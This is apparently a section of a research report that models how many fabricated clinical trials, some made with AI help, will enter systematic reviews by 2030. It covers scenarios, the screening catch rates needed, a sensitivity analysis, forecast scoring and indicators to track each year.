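The percentage of trials that are false can't keep doubling at a fixed rate for long, even while the number of false trials does. Suppose that 5 of every 100 trials are false now, that false trials double every 1.5 years and that the number of honest trials stays at 95. After three years there are 20 false trials among 115, or 17%. After six years there are 80 among 175, or 46%. Doubling the percentage instead would give 20% and 80%, then an impossible 320% after nine years.

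That arithmetic only keeps the share below 100%. The real ceiling must be much lower, because fabricators will run out of customers or journals will stop tolerating them. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China, in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write their papers or writing papers for others. Where participation is already that high, it can double only once more. The survey is weak evidence about other countries, or about trials in particular.

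A trend in flagged papers can break suddenly. Among the cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues screened, the yearly number flagged closely followed an exponential curve from 1999 to 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. A forecaster who had extended a four-year doubling time from 2022 would have expected 40% more flagged papers in 2024 than in 2022, and would have been wrong whatever caused the fall.

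Journals could quickly reduce the number of fakes if they acted on what they know. At *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns, who made up 0.25% of the journal's editors but had handled 30% of its retracted articles. The response has been slow so far. Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial journal indexes, each drop about a hundred journals a year, while roughly ten times as many publish paper-mill products.

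The high scenario below therefore caps false trials at a third of new trials. Ian Roberts thinks reviewers already find that share on some topics, so editors have evidently tolerated about that much in places. The cap is a judgement, and a lower one would be just as easy to defend.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Each scenario has one run without an AI effect and one with it. Both runs start from the same supply in 2026, and honest trials double every 15 years in every scenario.

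| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| False share of trials in 2026 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| False trials published in 2026 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Doubling time without AI | 15 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Supply with AI | No change | A third higher by 2030 | Doubles every 1.5 years, up to the ceiling |
| Inclusion rate | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Catch rate, fakes made by hand | 29% | 10% | 2% |
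| Catch rate, fakes made with AI | 14% | 5% | 1% |

The scenarios assume different effects of AI. In the low scenario, AI helps existing fabricators make better fakes but creates no new fabricators. In the middle scenario, it removes the cost of writing and inventing data, assumed to be a quarter of the cost of a fake. That raises output by a third by 2030, equivalent to doubling every 3.3 years instead of every five. The high scenario uses the fast case from the growth estimates. For simplicity, the runs with AI apply the lower catch rate to every false trial published from 2026 on.

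| Scenario | Newly pooled in 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | False share of newly pooled trials in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, without AI | 240 | 260 | 280 | 4% |
| Low, with AI | 240 | 290 | 330 | 4% |
| Middle, without AI | 670 | 890 | 1,170 | 10% |
| Middle, with AI | 680 | 960 | 1,420 | 12% |
| High, without AI | 1,940 | 2,740 | 3,870 | 23% |
| High, with AI | 1,940 | 3,230 | 5,150 | 29% |

The last column assumes that reviewers pool honest trials at the same rate and never reject one by mistake. Its figures do not depend on the uncertain count of 30,000 trials a year, so they are the better ones to debate.

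AI adds between 17% and 33% to the 2030 figures. This is small compared with the fifteenfold gap between the lowest and highest scenarios, most of which comes from uncertainty about how many false trials exist today. In the middle scenario, roughly three-quarters of the AI effect comes from extra fakes and the rest from fakes that are harder to catch.

If each pooled false trial appears in 2.7 reviews, as the retracted ones did, the 1,420 trials in the middle scenario would eventually contaminate about 3,800 reviews. Retracted trials appeared in an average of 13 meta-analyses each, which would mean about 18,600 contaminated meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues found that 16% of results gained or lost significance, and at that rate about 3,000 results would change. This is probably too high, since removing any trial can change a result and fakes that copy the existing evidence change fewer.

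The multiplier breaks down in the high scenario, where it implies nearly 14,000 contaminated reviews from the trials first pooled in 2030. Tang and Cai's search found about 20,000 life-science reviews a year, and many of those do not pool trials at all. Many reviews would have to include several false trials, so the number of contaminated reviews would be well below 14,000, but each would contain more false trials.

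### The backlog from 2026

Of the false trials published in 2026 that eventually enter a meta-analysis, 10% do so that year, 70% between 2027 and 2030, and 20% after that.

In the middle scenario without AI, if every fabricator stopped at the end of 2026, reviewers would still pool about 660 false trials for the first time in 2027, almost as many as the year before. They would pool 540 in 2028 and 240 in 2030. A journal policy that worked perfectly from January 2027 would therefore appear to be failing for at least a year.

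The delay also hides growth in the supply of false trials. In the middle scenario, AI raises the yearly supply by a third by 2030, but raises the number of false trials newly pooled in reviews by only a fifth. Reviews examined in 2028 will mostly contain trials from 2026 and earlier, so they may show little change even if the supply has grown.

### What screening would have to achieve

Reviewers can hold the number of pooled false trials level only if the share that gets past them falls as fast as the supply rises:

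catch rate needed = 1 − (1 − current catch rate) / growth in supply

If reviewers now catch 20% of fabricated studies and the supply quadruples, they must catch 80% to keep the number they miss from rising, because the share they miss must fall from 80% to 20%. If they now catch 5%, they would need to catch 53% if supply doubled and 76% if it quadrupled.

Current methods can't reach those targets. A team that runs every available check catches about 39% of hand-made fakes and 19% of AI-made ones. If every review team in the world did this, the share of AI-made fakes caught would rise from 5% to 19%, which would offset a 17% increase in their supply. In the middle scenario, supply grows that much in about nine months. The share of hand-made fakes caught would rise from 10% to 39%, which would offset almost three years of growth at a five-year doubling time.

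Assuming a constant catch rate is also optimistic. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricators adapt, so "any single-layer system degrades over time". A forecaster who expects no new detection methods should lower the catch rate each year.

Expanding current screening seems unlikely to keep up with fabricated studies. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that researchers should design scientific work for verification as well as communication. For trials, that could mean hospitals routinely confirming enrolment numbers, which would add little work for honest teams but make fabrication much harder. The scenarios don't account for such a change, which could push the catch rate far outside the range of 1% to 30%.

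### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input at a time in the middle scenario with AI, where the 2030 figure is 1,420.

| Input | Range | Newly pooled false trials in 2030 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials published per year | 10,000 to 50,000 | 470 to 2,370 | 5.0 |
| False share of trials now | 5% to 20% | 710 to 2,840 | 4.0 |
| Doubling time after 2026 | 15 to 1.5 years | 1,030 to 2,450 | 2.4 |
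| Inclusion rate | 25% to 50% | 1,010 to 2,030 | 2.0 |
| Typical lag | 3 years to 1 year | 1,160 to 1,690 | 1.5 |
| Catch rate | 30% to 1% | 1,050 to 1,490 | 1.4 |

The number of trials has the largest effect on the total, but it is the least interesting uncertainty because it scales honest and false trials alike, leaving the false share of pooled trials unchanged. Counting the separate trials described in a few hundred Trialstreamer records could also settle it with little effort.

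Research money would be best spent on estimating what share of today's trials are false, because the best evidence for this input still comes from one anaesthetist's judgement of one journal's submissions. If a cancer or cardiology journal asked for patient data with every trial submitted over a year, the results would reduce the forecast's uncertainty more than another decade of retraction counts.

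The growth rate matters more the further ahead one forecasts. By 2033, using a 1.5-year doubling time instead of a 15-year one changes the forecast nearly fourfold, even with the ceiling in place, which makes the growth rate as important as today's false share. The debate over how fast AI will multiply fakes therefore mostly affects forecasts for the 2030s.

The catch rate comes last partly because its range is so narrow. Within that range, no plausible choice rescues or ruins the forecast.

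### Separating AI from the earlier trend

Paper mills were growing before ChatGPT, so a rise in their output after 2022 is not necessarily due to AI. The usual method is to fit a trend to the earlier years, project it forward with an uncertainty range, and check whether later counts fall outside it.

*Psychotherapy Research During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* compared the number of psychotherapy trials with simulations based on the growth before 2021. The count rose from 205 in 2019 to 277 in 2021. The simulations gave a range of 284 to 343 trials for 2022, but only 241 appeared. The 2023 count also fell short. The paper concludes that chance is an unlikely explanation and that pandemic disruption is a plausible one. This method can show that a trend changed, but it can't establish the cause.

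The possible causes of a change in the share of false trials are hard to separate, because chatbots spread at about the time that Wiley cleaned up the Hindawi journals and publishers began to share screening tools. Comparing single-centre with multicentre trials would help. AI should matter most for small trials at a single hospital, because a large multicentre trial has outside statisticians and many witnesses, who make fabrication harder. If the false share rose from 10% to 15% in single-centre trials and from 2% to 3% in multicentre ones, the four-point difference between the increases would be a better estimate of AI's effect than the full five points. That estimate would still include the effect of anything else that influenced single-centre trials more, such as a new promotion rule for hospital doctors.

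A count of fake studies based on copied rows or impossible averages could fall while the number of fakes rose. The forecast should therefore track fakes over time with tests that check facts AI can't change, such as whether a hospital has records of the patients.

Publication delays also limit the forecast. Someone who decided to fake a trial in 2023, registered it in advance and claimed 18 months of recruitment could hardly have published before 2025. Trials typically take another two years to reach reviews, so these would start to appear in them from about 2027. Unregistered fakes can appear sooner, but before 2028 there will be very little data for estimating AI's effect on reviews.

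### Scoring a forecast when the truth is hidden

A forecaster needs an outcome that someone can eventually check. The best one here is the share of newly pooled trials that are false, which in 2030 is 4%, 12% or 29% in the three scenarios with AI. An independent team could randomly select 200 of the trials that reviews pooled for the first time that year and investigate each one. If the investigation were accurate and the true share were 12%, the estimate would usually fall between about 8% and 17%, which is enough to tell the scenarios apart.

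It would not isolate the AI effect, because distinguishing 12% from the 10% expected without AI would take about 1,900 trials, even with a perfect investigation.

A checklist isn't accurate enough for this purpose. If it flags 30% of false trials and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, it would flag about 20% of the sample in the low scenario and 23% in the high one, which is too small a difference to detect with a sample of 200. The team would have to ask for patient data and confirmation from the hospital, then report a range. The low end would count trials that nobody confirmed as honest, and the high end would count them as false.

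Retractions are easier to count but can take years. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, 31% of retractions came more than three years after publication and 18% more than five. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found much shorter times to retraction for newer papers, but any slow retractions of those papers have yet to happen. A fair comparison therefore follows each cohort for the same length of time, for example by comparing the shares of trials published in 2022 and 2026 that journals retract within three years. The 2026 figure will be available at the end of 2029.

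Yearly retraction totals are a poor forecasting target because one publisher can change them sharply. In rheumatology, Hindawi accounted for 74 of the 105 articles retracted in 2023.

Forecasters should give ranges, and a scoring rule should reward ranges that are both narrow and right. For an 80% range, a standard rule adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the outcome missed it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% to 16% for the false share and another gives 2% to 30%. If the outcome is 17%, the first scores 8 + 10 = 18 and the second scores 28, so the narrow forecast scores better even though the outcome fell just outside it. If the outcome is 20%, the first scores 8 + 40 = 48 and the second still scores 28, so the wide forecast scores better.

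Yes-or-no questions can settle sooner, such as whether, by the end of 2028, any journal will retract a randomised trial because a language model invented its patient data. A forecaster who says 60% would get a Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

An analyst could test part of the formula today using Xu and colleagues' list of retracted trials and the reviews that pooled them. The analyst would estimate the inclusion rate and lag from reviews published up to 2018, predict how many of the remaining trials would enter reviews between 2019 and 2024, and compare the prediction with the list. This would test the inclusion rate and lag but not the supply of fabricated studies, which is the most uncertain part of the formula.

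### What to track each year

Each indicator below informs one input, and most already have a starting value.

| Indicator | Latest value | Input it informs |
|---|---|---|
| False share of submissions at a journal that demands patient data | About 20% at *Anaesthesia*, 2019–2020 | Supply |
| Share of a year's trials that journals retract within three years | None published | Growth in supply |
| Trials whose patient data an investigation traces to a language model | Few if any | AI effect |
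| Invented references per 10,000 papers | About 57 in early 2026, according to CIDRAP | Speed of AI uptake, indirectly |
| Median time from a review's last search to publication | 8 months, for reviews from 2009–2011 | Lag |
| Share of new reviews that report a trustworthiness check | None published | Catch rate |
| Affected reviews published after a journal had retracted one of their trials | 38% | Catch rate |
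| Cochrane reviews that pool work by authors with 24 or more retractions | 32 of 9,323 | Catch rate |

The easiest missing number to measure would be the share of reviews that report a trustworthiness check. A researcher could read a random sample of 300 new reviews in a few weeks and replace the guesses of 4%, 25% and 75% behind the catch rates with a measured share. A sudden rise in that share would be the earliest sign that other teams were following Cochrane's endorsement of INSPECT-SR.

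The count of invented references will change first, because it responds to AI use within months, but a fall may only mean that publishers have started checking references automatically. CIDRAP reports that the audit team wants research integrity databases to record invented references as a separate category. A separate category for AI-generated patient data would be more useful for forecasting.

When one indicator changes, a forecaster should adjust only the input beside it. If *Anaesthesia* found twice as many false submissions next year, the forecaster should first check whether the journal had changed its checks or the countries from which it requests data, and raise the supply estimate only if neither had changed.
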